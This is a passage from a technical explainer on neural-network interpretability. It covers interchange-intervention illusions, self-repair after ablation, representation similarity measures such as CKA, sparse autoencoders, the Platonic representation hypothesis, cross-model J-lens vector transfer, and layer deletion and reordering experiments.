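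Now patch the Japanese state along the direction $(1, 1)$, with the French state as donor. The direction of length 1 is $u = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, so the two states have the components $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$ along it, which differ by $\sqrt{2}$. The patched state is

$$h' = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} + \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

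and the output changes from 0 to 1. Patching in the other direction gives $(0, -1)$ and an output of $-1$. An experimenter might conclude that $(1, 1)$ carries the country and that later layers use it. The table shows why this is wrong, using the Japanese state and the French donor each time.

| What the patch replaces | Patched state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $(-1, 0)$ | 0 |
| The first coordinate | $(1, 0)$ | 0 |
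| The second coordinate | $(-1, 0)$ | 0 |
| The component along $(1, 1)$ | $(0, 1)$ | 1 |
| The whole state | $(1, 0)$ | 0 |

The difference in the first coordinate determines how far the patch moves the state, but the patch changes the second coordinate as well. Patching the whole state has no effect, even though it transfers everything the French state contains. Comparing the two patches is a useful check, because a partial patch with a larger effect than the full one is suspicious. The value 1 in the second coordinate is also suspicious, since it never occurs in ordinary runs.

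A search for the direction with the largest effect would lead to this mistake. Patching along $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ changes the output by $2\cos\theta\sin\theta = \sin 2\theta$, which is largest at 45 degrees, the direction $(1, 1)$. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* shows that the same problem can arise when patching subspaces with many dimensions, and argues that suitable weakly active directions are likely to exist in a large state.

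An ordinary swap of J-lens vectors, as used in Claude, is less exposed to this illusion than a search for effective directions. In the example, the derivative of the output is $(0, 1)$, so J-lens vectors would lie along the second coordinate. Both states have a zero component in that direction, so a swap would change nothing. But real J-lens vectors are noisy averages, so the protection is imperfect. It also doesn't extend to steering or double-strength swaps, which can push a coordinate beyond its usual values.

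### Self-repair after ablation

Ablation can also make a component look unimportant when it isn't. If later components compensate for the loss, the output changes less than it otherwise would. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this by comparing the change in a token's final score with the change in the ablated head's own direct contribution to it:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

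If a head directly adds 3 to the score of the right answer, removing that contribution should lower the score by 3. If the score falls by only 1, the self-repair is $-1 - (-3) = 2$. In Pythia-1B, the study replaced the outputs of individual heads with their outputs on other inputs and measured the effects on a million tokens of text. Self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers, but it was imperfect, so ablating them still made a small, noticeable difference.

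Some of this self-repair comes from components that normally lower an answer's score. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examined GPT-2 Small on sentences that the model has to continue with the correct one of two names. Three heads copy that name to the output, while certain later heads lower its score when earlier layers already predict it strongly. Without the copying heads, these later heads suppress the name less, so its score partly recovers. Two suppressing heads accounted for 39 percent of the self-repair. Other heads acted as backups through a different mechanism.

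A small loss after ablation can therefore mean either that the model didn't use the component or that something else took over. He and Wu deliberately created the second case by training a version of their model with an extra route between the modules. Cutting the shared channel then had little effect, but patching its messages showed that the model did use them.

Claude might likewise have still been able to do some tasks after the J-space ablation because other representations compensated. The Spanish experiment makes this less likely for text continuation. The swap left in place a strong, wrong signal that changed Claude's answers to other questions, but Claude still continued the text in Spanish. Self-repair remains a possible explanation for the tasks tested only by ablation.

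### With unrestricted maps, any network fits any algorithm

The interventions so far assume that a concept corresponds to a direction or a sparse sum of directions. A more general test drops this assumption and allows any map between the network's states and the variables of a proposed algorithm, such as "country" and "capital". The experimenter translates a state into these variables, changes the country, translates back and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that such a test can match any network to any algorithm, under assumptions they consider reasonable.

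If the map is flexible enough, an intervention can succeed even when the network doesn't represent what the map reads from it. Suppose a network has memorised "Paris" for the champagne prompt and "Tokyo" for the sake prompt without representing a country. We define a map that labels the champagne state "France" and the sake state "Japan". To change the country from France to Japan, we use the map to translate "Japan" back into the sake state, and the network outputs "Tokyo". The intervention succeeds every time, but only because the map itself links products to countries and the network then gives its memorised answer.

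This causal experiment has the same problem as an overly powerful probe. Allowing only linear maps prevents such arbitrary relabelling, but the definition of a causal match doesn't require linearity. Sutter and colleagues argue that without this restriction, researchers have no principled way to trade off a map's complexity against its accuracy. A claim that later layers use "France" therefore depends on an assumption about how networks encode information.

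One reason to start with linear maps is that attention heads and MLPs can read a linear code in their first step. Another is that, according to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), no pretrained large language model is known to realise a causal variable nonlinearly. Some of these models have features that need several dimensions, such as a plane instead of a line, but those are still linear in the relevant sense.

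The absence of known cases is weak evidence, however, because most searches have used linear tools. The same paper reports a clear exception in which small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, store the sequence in nested, onion-like representations that no linear map captures.

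## Whether two layers hold the same representation: similarity measures

Probes, lenses and interventions are used to find one piece of content at a time, such as "France". Similarity measures compare two layers as a whole and need no labels. The experimenter runs the same $n$ inputs through the network and records the states at both layers as the rows of two matrices, $X$ and $Y$. The experimenter then centres each matrix by subtracting its column means, and computes a single number from the two.

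### Which differences to ignore

Two layers almost never hold identical numbers, so a useful measure has to ignore some differences. It might ignore any difference that an invertible linear map can undo, because multiplying the states by an invertible matrix $A$ doesn't change the network's output if the next layer's weights absorb $A^{-1}$.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, prove that a measure that ignores invertible linear maps ignores too much when each state has at least as many numbers as there are inputs. For example, if two inputs have the states $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, an invertible linear map can turn them into $(3, 1)$ and $(2, 5)$, or into any other two vectors that don't lie on one line through the origin. The measure therefore can't tell layers with these states apart. For Gemma-3-4B-it, whose states have 2,560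 numbers, a meaningful comparison with such a measure would need more than 2,560 inputs.

Kornblith and colleagues also argue that the scale of each direction matters. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most, and networks that start from different random weights often end up with similar directions of largest variance. Their preferred measure ignores only rotations, reflections and changes of overall scale, which all preserve the relative distances between states.

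This measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. It starts from a table of similarities between inputs, $XX^{\top}$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the dot product of the states for inputs $i$ and $j$. The second layer has its own table, $YY^{\top}$, and linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables when we treat each as one long vector. For centred data this equals

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F \, \|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

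where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. A survey, *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), counts CKA among the most widely used measures of its kind.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is the more permissive measure. It finds the weighted sum of $X$'s columns and the weighted sum of $Y$'s columns that correlate most strongly, then finds further pairs in the same way, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score is the average of the squared correlations, and applying an invertible linear map to $X$ or $Y$ doesn't change it.

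Procrustes distance measures how far apart the states remain after the best rotation or reflection $Q$:

$$\min_Q \|X - YQ\|_F^2 = \|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\,\|Y^{\top}X\|_*$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches its main directions. Rescaling $X$ and $Y$ to length 1 removes overall scale, and $\|Y^{\top}X\|_*$ then measures their similarity, with a maximum of 1 for a perfect match.

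Model stitching tests how later layers behave instead of comparing geometry. The experimenter runs one network up to a chosen layer, passes the state through a learned map, usually linear, and feeds the result into the later layers of another network. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) calls this a rigorous test of whether two sets of states are functionally interchangeable. The test ignores differences that the map can undo or that the later layers don't use. But a map trained on the task's labels can do part of the task itself, as a powerful probe can.

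### A rotated layer and a replaced one

Let $a$ and $b$ each be $+1$ or $-1$, independently and with equal probability. One layer holds $(a, b)$, and the next rotates every state by 90 degrees, to $(-b, a)$. The rotation preserves all dot products between states, so CKA is exactly 1. A probe that reads $a$ from the first coordinate is always right at the first layer. At the second layer the same probe reads $-b$, which agrees with $a$ only half the time. A new probe could still recover $a$ and $b$ from the second layer, but the two layers encode them in different directions.

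Now add a third independent value, $c$. One layer holds $(10a, b)$ and the next holds $(10a, c)$. With eight inputs, one for each combination of signs, the matrices are

$$X^{\top}X = Y^{\top}Y = \begin{pmatrix} 800 & 0 \\ 0 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Y^{\top}X = \begin{pmatrix} 800 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and CKA is $800^2 / (800^2 + 8^2)$, or 0.9999. No reader of any kind can recover $b$ from the second layer, so a near-perfect score doesn't show that the first layer's content persists.

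The table gives the result of each measure for both examples.

| Measure | What it ignores | Rotated layer | Layer with $b$ replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection, overall scale | 1 | 0.9999 |
| Procrustes similarity | Rotation, reflection, overall scale | 1 | 0.99 |
| CCA | Any invertible linear map | 1 | 0.5 |
| Linear stitching | Any invertible linear map, and content the later layers don't use | Output unchanged | Output can change only if later layers use $b$ |

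CCA detects the loss of $b$ because it gives every direction equal weight, but that includes directions that hold only noise. A common remedy, SVCCA, first discards the directions with the least variance. With a threshold of 99 percent of the variance, it would keep only $a$ here and return 1.

A formula in Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, makes CKA's preference explicit. Let $\lambda_X^i$ be the variance of $X$ along its $i$-th principal component and $u_X^i$ the normalised values of the inputs on that component. Then

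$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_X^i \lambda_Y^j \,(u_X^i \cdot u_Y^j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda_X^i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda_Y^j)^2}}$$

Each match between components is weighted by the product of their variances. In the example, $a$ has 100 times the variance of $b$, so it has 10,000 times the weight.

Real networks have the same problem. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) reports that when Ding and colleagues removed low-variance components from a network's states, probing accuracy fell significantly but CKA hardly changed. The J-space accounted for at most 10 percent of the variance in Claude, so CKA between whole states could stay high while the words readable from them changed.

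### Blocks of similar layers

Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to match the layers of networks trained from different random starting weights, which earlier measures had failed to do. Networks trained on different image datasets had similar early layers but different later ones. *ContraSim* (2023) recounts that more than half the layers of a very deep convolutional network closely resembled the last. Peng (2019) adds that classification accuracy in that network levelled off less than halfway up, which suggests that the remaining layers contributed little.

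Later studies found that in very deep or wide residual networks for image classification, a long run of neighbouring layers has almost the same representation according to CKA. These layers form a bright square in a heatmap of similarities between all pairs of layers, a pattern researchers call block structure. It occurs when the network is large relative to its training set. Inside the block, the first principal component explains most of the variance and is nearly the same at every layer. Two networks with the same architecture and different random starting weights both have a block, but the representations in the two blocks are highly dissimilar.

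Nguyen and colleagues traced the component to a small group of pictures whose values on it were orders of magnitude above the median. The dominant pictures for one network had blue backgrounds, and those for another network of the same design had white ones. Plain pictures in the same colour as those backgrounds activated the layers even more strongly. When they left out the most dominant 10 percent of test pictures, the block disappeared in all three networks they examined, and in one of them leaving out 1 percent was enough.

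The removal test shows that these pictures cause the block in the heatmap, but they don't necessarily make the layers redundant. Once the first component explains nearly all the variance, CKA reduces to the squared cosine between the two layers' first components. In such a network, "blue background" corresponds to $a$ in the second example, and all the network's information about the object in the picture may correspond to $b$. The heatmap is therefore good evidence that the response to blue persists across layers, but poor evidence about whether the information about the object does.

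Nguyen and colleagues also reduced the block by varying the colours of the training pictures. Penalising a dominant first component removed it without hurting accuracy on new pictures, so the block is not evidence of a necessary stage of processing. The same check is needed for heatmaps of other models, including the one in which the J-lens vectors of Claude's layers form blocks.

### When CKA is too low or too high

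CKA can also report a large difference where hardly anything has changed. Davari and colleagues take a layer's states, copy them and move one input in the copy further and further away from the rest. As the distance grows, the CKA between original and copy approaches

$$\frac{1}{n-1} \cdot \frac{\|\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|^2} \cdot \sqrt{D}$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the original state of the moved input and $D$ is the effective number of dimensions that the states occupy. With 10,001 inputs, 25 effective dimensions and a moved state of typical length, the limit is $5/10{,}000$, or 0.0005. All but one of the states are identical, and the next layer can ignore even the moved one if none of its weights responds to the direction of the move.

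The same mathematics applies to moving a whole group of points. If a plane separates two classes, one can push the classes apart without changing the separating plane or the width of the margin. The same linear classifier works equally well on both versions, but CKA drops. Davari and colleagues also trained networks to have higher or lower CKA scores without substantially changing their behaviour. A CKA score, whether high or low, therefore doesn't prove whether later layers receive the same content.

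Chance adds a further error, which Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, trace to the width and depth of the networks. Suppose the states at two layers are independent noise, with $d$ numbers of variance 1 for each of $n$ inputs. Every entry of $Y^{\top}X$ is a sum of $n$ random products, so its square is about $n$, and the $d^2$ entries add up to $nd^2$. The matrix $X^{\top}X$ has $d$ diagonal entries of about $n$ as well as the random ones, so its squares add up to about $n^2d + nd^2$. The score for two unrelated layers is then roughly

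$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{nd^2}{n^2d + nd^2} = \frac{d}{n + d}$$

With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.5 for states of 1,024 numbers and 0.89 for states of 8,192. The bias is usually smaller for real states, which vary mainly along a few directions, but it grows with width in the same way.

When researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest similarity score, depth inflates that score because deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare. Two 40-layer networks have 1,600 pairs, compared with 100 for two 10-layer networks.

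To correct both errors, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one network, so that its state for one picture stands opposite the other network's state for a different picture. They repeat the whole analysis on the shuffled data, including the search for the best pair of layers, and find the score $\tau$ that only 5 percent of the shuffles exceed. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right)$$

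With a threshold of 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2. The method works for any similarity measure, and for CKA it closely matches an existing analytical correction called debiasing. It doesn't help with the second example, because the similarity due to $a$ is real.

### One dictionary for several layers

A sparse autoencoder gives a more detailed comparison than a single score. It learns a dictionary of directions $d_i$, usually many more than the state has numbers, and describes each state as a sum of a few of them:

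$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i, \qquad f_i \ge 0, \text{ with most } f_i = 0$$

The J-space has the same form, except that its directions come from the vocabulary. An autoencoder learns its directions from the states alone by minimising the error of the sum plus a penalty on the sizes of the $f_i$. A feature is a dictionary entry together with its strengths.

Two extensions of the method to several layers test different kinds of stability. A multi-layer sparse autoencoder uses the same directions $d_i$ at every layer. If one feature stays active on the same input from layer to layer, the layers share a code for it. A crosscoder uses one set of strengths $f_i$ for all layers but gives each feature a separate direction $d_i^{\,l}$ at each layer $l$, so it can follow content whose direction changes between layers.

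In the rotated example, the value $a$ lies along the first coordinate at one layer and the second coordinate at the next. A multi-layer autoencoder would need a separate feature for $a$ at each layer, but a crosscoder could use a single feature with two directions. In the example with $(10a, b)$ and $(10a, c)$, a crosscoder could give $b$ a direction only at the first layer and $c$ a direction only at the second, which would reveal the replacement that CKA misses. But $b$ accounts for only about 1 percent of the variance, so a crosscoder with too few features might omit it with little increase in reconstruction error.

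A crosscoder can also combine two different concepts into one feature because they occur together. Suppose an early layer represents "champagne", a later layer represents "France", and the two always appear together in the training texts. A single feature with one direction in each layer would describe both layers perfectly, even though the network inferred "France" from "champagne" in between. Testing the feature on prompts about French trains would separate the two concepts, since these prompts involve France but not champagne.

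The learned dictionary also depends on the random numbers used to start its training. Let "French" have the direction $(1, 0)$ and "wine" the direction $(0, 1)$. A dictionary with both entries describes the state $(1, 1)$ with two strengths of 1, so the penalty is 2. If it also has an entry for "French wine", in the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, it can describe the same state with a single strength of 1.41, which lowers the penalty to 1.41. The penalty therefore favors entries for combinations, but a dictionary can hold only some of them, and two training runs can learn different ones. One can measure how far two dictionaries agree by matching each direction in the first with the most similar direction in the second. A feature that recurs across runs is less likely to be an accident of training, though one that doesn't recur may still correspond to real content that the other dictionary divides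 up differently.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The same measures can compare different networks. If independently trained networks have similar representations in a middle layer, those representations are unlikely to be a quirk of one training run. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola propose that networks trained on different tasks and kinds of data are converging on the same statistical model of reality. On this view, a photograph and its caption both reflect the same events, and a network that learns enough from either kind of data will represent those events. They expect larger models and more varied training to strengthen the convergence.

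Some of the early evidence came from similarity scores that rose with model size, but width and depth can distort these scores. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with calibrated scores on 1,024 pairs of pictures and texts and 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes distance from 0.89 to 0.39.

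For another measure, mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation with ability stayed near 0.85 after the correction. This measure finds the ten inputs most similar to each input in each model and counts how many appear in both lists. For unrelated models, the expected overlap is $10/1023$, or about 1 percent, whatever their width. The models increasingly agreed on which inputs are close neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose refining the Platonic hypothesis into a weaker "Aristotelian" one, in which networks converge in their neighbourhoods rather than their overall geometry.

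Some philosophical critics object to inferring from similar representations that models capture reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the apparent alignment may partly reflect spurious correlations, which become more numerous as the space of possible correlations grows. Shuffling addresses the concern about chance, but it can't rule out that both models rely on the same superficial clue, such as beach scenes in pictures and holiday words in captions. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) defends alignment between models but calls the Platonic account of it unmotivated. It asks in what sense a network "knows" the distribution of events in the world, and whether such knowledge is meant literally. The weaker claim that models align is enough for the question of readable layers, since a shared structure can be useful to a reader whether or not it mirrors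 reality.

### J-lens vectors in 23 language models

Murphy and Brostow, in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, ask whether states also affect outputs in similar ways across models. For each model and layer, they compute the cosine between every pair of J-lens vectors for 1,456 English words that are single tokens in every model. They then use debiased CKA to compare the tables of cosines from two models. The rows of these tables are words, whereas the earlier studies used states for different inputs, so dominant inputs can't produce a high score the way they did in the image networks.

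The 23 models came from five families and had between 160 million and 32 billion parameters. Over 207 pairs of models from different families, the average CKA rose from 0.50 at the first block to 0.78 at 87 percent depth. Shuffling the words gave a CKA of 0.002. Mutual nearest-neighbour similarity also rose with depth. Murphy and Brostow compared models at fixed depths, so the rise doesn't come from searching for the best pair of layers.

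Some agreement is expected because J-lens vectors are built from the unembedding, and the unembeddings alone scored 0.64. When Murphy and Brostow kept each model's unembedding but replaced its layers with random ones, the score was 0.57, because the additive update rule lets the unembedding's structure pass through untrained layers. After they subtracted each unembedding's predictions from the tables, the remainders still agreed at 0.40 in early layers and 0.54 in late ones. Removing the effect of word co-occurrence statistics left a score of 0.72. The layers therefore contribute agreement of their own, though less than one might infer from the score of 0.78.

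At the final state the J-lens makes no correction, so its vectors are the rows of the unembedding and the score must fall back to 0.64. On this measure, the models resemble one another more in their late-middle layers than at their outputs.

Murphy and Brostow tested whether the agreement has practical consequences. They used 6,000 words to fit a rotation from one model's J-lens vectors to another's, then rotated the vectors of 300 other words and added them to the second model's states. Steering a model towards "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor", so they recorded each rotated vector's side effects on some 2,500 other words and compared them with those of the second model's own vector for the same word. Across 56 pairings, the rank correlation between the two sets of side effects was 0.78 in the middle layers and 0.72 in late ones. The best linear map, which can also stretch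 and shear, reached 0.85 and 0.78.

The rotation thus keeps about 92 percent of the linear map's correlation. This figure compares patterns of side effects, not the strength of the steering. In late layers the strength was the same: both maps raised the log-probability of the intended word by 17.6 nats (units of the natural logarithm), slightly more than the second model's own vector did. The linear map's small advantage in correlation came mostly from rescaling. When Murphy and Brostow adjusted for how much each model's vectors vary along different directions before rotating, the correlations rose to 0.84 and 0.77.

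Normalisation partly explains why a rotation is nearly enough. It rescales every state to length 1 before it reaches the next layer, so that layer's weights cannot undo a stretch along one coordinate. Suppose a model with two coordinates stretches the first by a factor of 2. After rescaling, the states $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are unchanged, so a linear correction would have to leave every vector alone. But $(1, 1)$ becomes $(2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$ instead of $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and needs correcting. No linear map can do both, so the stretch would change what the model computes. The next layer's weights can undo a rotation, but rotations preserve the angles between vectors, so these angles are a real property of each model.

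This doesn't explain why two models should have the same angles. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that the Platonic hypothesis does, because models that learn the same relations among concepts would differ only by a rotation, but they haven't tested this. When they replaced normalisation in a small vision transformer with a different operation, the rotation did no worse relative to the linear map, so normalisation is not the full explanation. The match is also only approximate. The Procrustes similarity between language models was 0.77, compared with 0.40 for shuffled words. When two models each used their own vectors for the same word, the side effects correlated at only about 0.45 to 0.5.

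### From words to pictures and videos

The rotation also works between language and vision. Murphy and Brostow used 1,446 words to fit a rotation from a language model's J-lens vectors to those for the image patches of Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. They then took the vector for "elephant" minus the vector for "dog" from the language model Llama 3.1 8B, rotated it and added it to the patches of a dog photograph. Qwen3-VL answered that the photograph showed an elephant. Over 24 pairs of objects and four source models, such edits produced the new object's name in 87 percent of tests, compared with 99 percent for Qwen3-VL's own vectors and 51 percent for rotated word vectors based on co-occurrence statistics.

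When the experimenters put two dog photographs side by side and added the vector to one half, Qwen3-VL identified the new object in that half alone in 92 percent of tests. Its answers to questions about properties, such as whether the object has legs or wheels, matched the new object in 74 percent of cases, up from 6 percent without the edit. But the edit also produced the new name 26 percent of the time on plain grey images, so some of its effect comes from pushing the model towards a word, regardless of what is in the picture.

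In the image generator SDXL, rotated vectors changed the object in 55 percent of the pictures, while SDXL's own vectors did so in 89 percent. The vectors entered through SDXL's text encoder. Both SDXL and Qwen3-VL were trained on pictures paired with text, which could explain the match.

Image classifiers that have never processed text provide a stricter test. Murphy and Brostow used 19 vision transformers trained to assign photographs to 1,000 numbered categories, and fitted the rotation on some of the category names. Vectors for other categories then worked when transferred in either direction, in all 437 pairings with language models. Adding a rotated word vector to the patches raised the odds of the intended category about twentyfold relative to the others. On a logarithmic scale, this is only 23 percent of the effect of the classifier's own vector. The corresponding figure for transfer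 from classifier to language model is 20 percent. Two thirds of the gain also went to closely related categories, so much of what transfers is a general idea such as "some kind of dog".

Eight video classifiers trained to recognise 400 human actions, including a purely convolutional network, agreed more closely with one another. A rotation fitted on 318 actions transferred 80 other actions between models of different families with 98 percent of the linear map's effect. Agreement between J-lens vectors rose with depth, while agreement between the states fell. Two layers can therefore become less alike in what they contain but more alike in how they affect the output, and a single similarity score would capture only one of these trends.

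The agreement between J-lens vectors did not extend to DINOv2 and DINOv3, vision models that learn from pictures without labels. Murphy and Brostow trained a linear classifier on top of these models and computed J-lens vectors through it. The models' states had neighbourhoods similar to those in language models, scoring 0.215, where 0 is chance. Their J-lens vectors scored 0.140, less than the 0.174 for the same networks with random layers, and the score fell as the models grew. For image encoders trained to match pictures with captions, the agreement came from the half of the model that processes text. V-JEPA 2, a video model whose encoder also learned without labels, did agree with the others, but its vectors were computed through a larger classifier with four attention layers.

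## Refinement or replacement: what later layers do to an earlier reading

A lens can read "Lyon" from a middle layer of a model that goes on to answer "Paris". On the refinement view, the state holds a single running estimate of the output that each layer improves, so "Lyon" was an early version of that estimate. On the replacement view, later layers compute something new and may discard what was there, so "Lyon" may have had little to do with the answer.

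The post *interpreting GPT* proposed a version of the refinement picture for GPT-2, in which the model almost immediately turns each token into a guess about the next one, then adjusts that guess layer by layer. After "an aut", for example, the logit lens first showed "oreceptor" and later "oregressive". Other examples fit this picture less well. When a text repeated itself word for word, the lens showed the repetition only in the upper half of the network, even after several repetitions.

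The two pictures make different predictions.

| Observation | Refinement | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Lens readings across layers | Move steadily towards the output | Jump, or pass through content unlike the output |
| Removing or swapping layers | Makes the output slightly worse | Deprives later layers of what they need, so the output breaks down |
| Stopping early | Gives a rougher version of the answer | Gives something other than the answer |

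Removing layers is a weaker test than the table suggests. Suppose four layers each add a fixed amount to the lead of "Paris" over "Lyon". In one network they add 1, 1, 1 and 1, so every intermediate reading is "Paris". In another they add −1, −1, −1 and 5, so the intermediate reading is "Lyon" until the last layer changes the lead from −3 to 2. Both networks still output "Paris" if we delete any one of the first three layers or run all four in a different order. Tolerance to deletion therefore shows that later layers don't depend heavily on the deleted one, but not that the earlier reading was an early version of the answer.

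### Deleting and reordering layers

The first such experiments used image networks. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) trained a 110-layer residual network, arranged in 54 blocks, to classify small photographs. They then deleted blocks without retraining, so each deleted block's input passed unchanged to the next block. Deleting a single block had no noticeable effect on accuracy, except for modest losses at the blocks that shrink the feature maps. In a 15-layer version of VGG, an older design without additive updates, deleting any one layer reduced accuracy to chance.

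Writing out the update rule for two blocks suggests why:

$$y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big)$$

With two residual blocks, the input can reach the output through both blocks, through either one, or through neither, which makes four paths. A network of $n$ blocks has $2^n$ paths, and deleting a block leaves half of them, whereas deleting a layer from VGG removes its only path. When Veit and colleagues deleted 10 of the 54 blocks, $2^{44}$ paths remained and the error was around 20 percent. The error rose smoothly as they deleted or shuffled more blocks, much as the error of an ensemble rises when models are removed. However, the paths are not independent, because the second block receives the sum $y_0 + f_1(y_0)$ and, being nonlinear, can respond to the combination.

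Belrose and colleagues repeated the deletion experiment in transformers and found that only the first layer was crucial. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) both deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, using a million tokens of text. The models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original prediction accuracy. But without the first layer, they spread their predictions over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia, though not in GPT-2. In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one, so a layer can still contribute when it runs one step too early or too late.

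Lad and colleagues propose four stages of processing, with fuzzy boundaries. The earliest layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. The next layers build up features of the text, and here probes improve considerably while the logit lens shows little progress towards the output. From about halfway, units that raise the scores of particular tokens become common, peaking at around 85 percent depth. In the last layers, units that lower scores outnumber those that raise them. Only the last two stages resemble the refinement of a prediction. If a model stopped during the second stage, its internal state would be richer than in the first, but its answer would be hardly any better.

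In *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024), Sun, Pickett and colleagues rearranged whole stretches of middle layers, mainly in Llama 2 7B and BERT. The table lists the arrangements from least to most damaging.

| Rank | What happens to the middle layers |
|---|---|
| 1 | All run side by side on the same input, and their averaged output goes through them again, three passes in all |
| 2 | They run in random order |
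| 3 | They run in reverse order |
| 4 | They run side by side once, and the model averages their outputs |
| 5 | The model skips them |
| 6 | Copies of the middlemost layer replace them |

Running layers in the wrong order did less damage than removing them, so the layers must have made some use of states from layers that do not normally come just before them. This is evidence for a shared code in the middle of the network, because a layer can only read content that lies along directions it responds to. But replacing the other layers with copies of one layer did more damage than removing them, which suggests that the layers do not all make the same improvement. Sun and colleagues found that repeating a layer pushed the state away from the states that later layers normally receive.

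Changing the layer order harmed arithmetic and reasoning most. With its middle layers run in parallel, Llama set up the right calculations for a shopping problem but computed $16.50 \times 3$ as 50.50 instead of 49.50. One would expect this damage if later steps need the results of earlier ones. Pythia 6.9B was less robust than Llama or Mistral, especially to changes in layer order.

### Do similar states mean idle layers?

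Sun and colleagues also found high cosine similarity between the states of middle layers. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) show in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* why high similarity doesn't imply that these layers do little. If every layer adds an update of the same size and spread, uncorrelated with all the others, the state after layer $m$ is a sum of $m$ updates. The first $l$ of these make up the state after an earlier layer $l$, and the CKA between the two states is $l/m$. For layers 31 and 32 this is 0.97, even though layer 32's update is uncorrelated with all the earlier ones.

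They summarise all pairs of layers in a single number, the effective depth. They write it in terms of the distance between layers, but it amounts to

$$D_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{l,m} \mathrm{CKA}(H_l, H_m)}$$

where $H_l$ holds the states at layer $l$. The value is $L$ if all $L$ layers are unrelated and 1 if they are all alike. With uncorrelated updates, the similarities add up to $L(L+1)/2$, so $D_{\mathrm{eff}} = 2L/(L+1)$, which is always below 2. A 32-layer model with a value of 1.9 may therefore be doing something new at every layer.

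Fifteen of the sixteen language models that Gahtan and colleagues measured fell below this reference, by 20 to 44 percent. Most of the shortfall disappeared once they accounted for correlations between different layers' updates. Layers that keep adjusting the same estimate should produce correlated updates, but the correlation is weak evidence that they do this. CKA ignores rotations, so correlated updates need not point in the same direction.

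A more direct approach is to compare each layer's update with the existing state. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the cosine between the two in Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems. A positive cosine means the update strengthens existing content, a negative cosine means it removes some, and a cosine near zero means it writes something new. For example, adding the update $(-2, 2)$ to the state $(3, 1)$ gives $(1, 3)$, and the cosine is −0.45. The updates strengthened existing content at first, then mostly removed it for the rest of the first half. Around the middle, they abruptly began to strengthen it again and became much smaller relative to the state. By this measure, the model replaces content in much of its first half and refines it in the second. However, new content doesn't show up in the cosine if the same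 update also erases or strengthens something else.

Csordás and colleagues then skipped one layer at a time and recorded how much each later layer's update changed. If $u_l$ is the update of layer $l$ in the normal run and $\bar{u}_l$ its update after the skip, the relative change is

$$\frac{\|u_l - \bar{u}_l\|}{\|u_l\|}$$

Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed the updates of later layers considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them little, even though these layers mattered just as much for the output. The late layers thus contribute to the prediction mostly without building on one another. Csordás and colleagues also skipped layers only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half then had little effect, except for a few layers at the top.

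They found no sign that harder problems use more layers. For each difficulty level of a mathematics dataset, and each number of steps in a set of factual questions, they averaged the layer numbers, weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens. The average did not rise with difficulty. They infer that the model does not solve a problem by combining the results of subproblems. This is hard to reconcile with the experiments in which replacing "spider" with "ant" changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6. Both findings could hold if two steps can fit into the layers that a simpler question also uses, without raising the average. The test also had only 20 questions per level.

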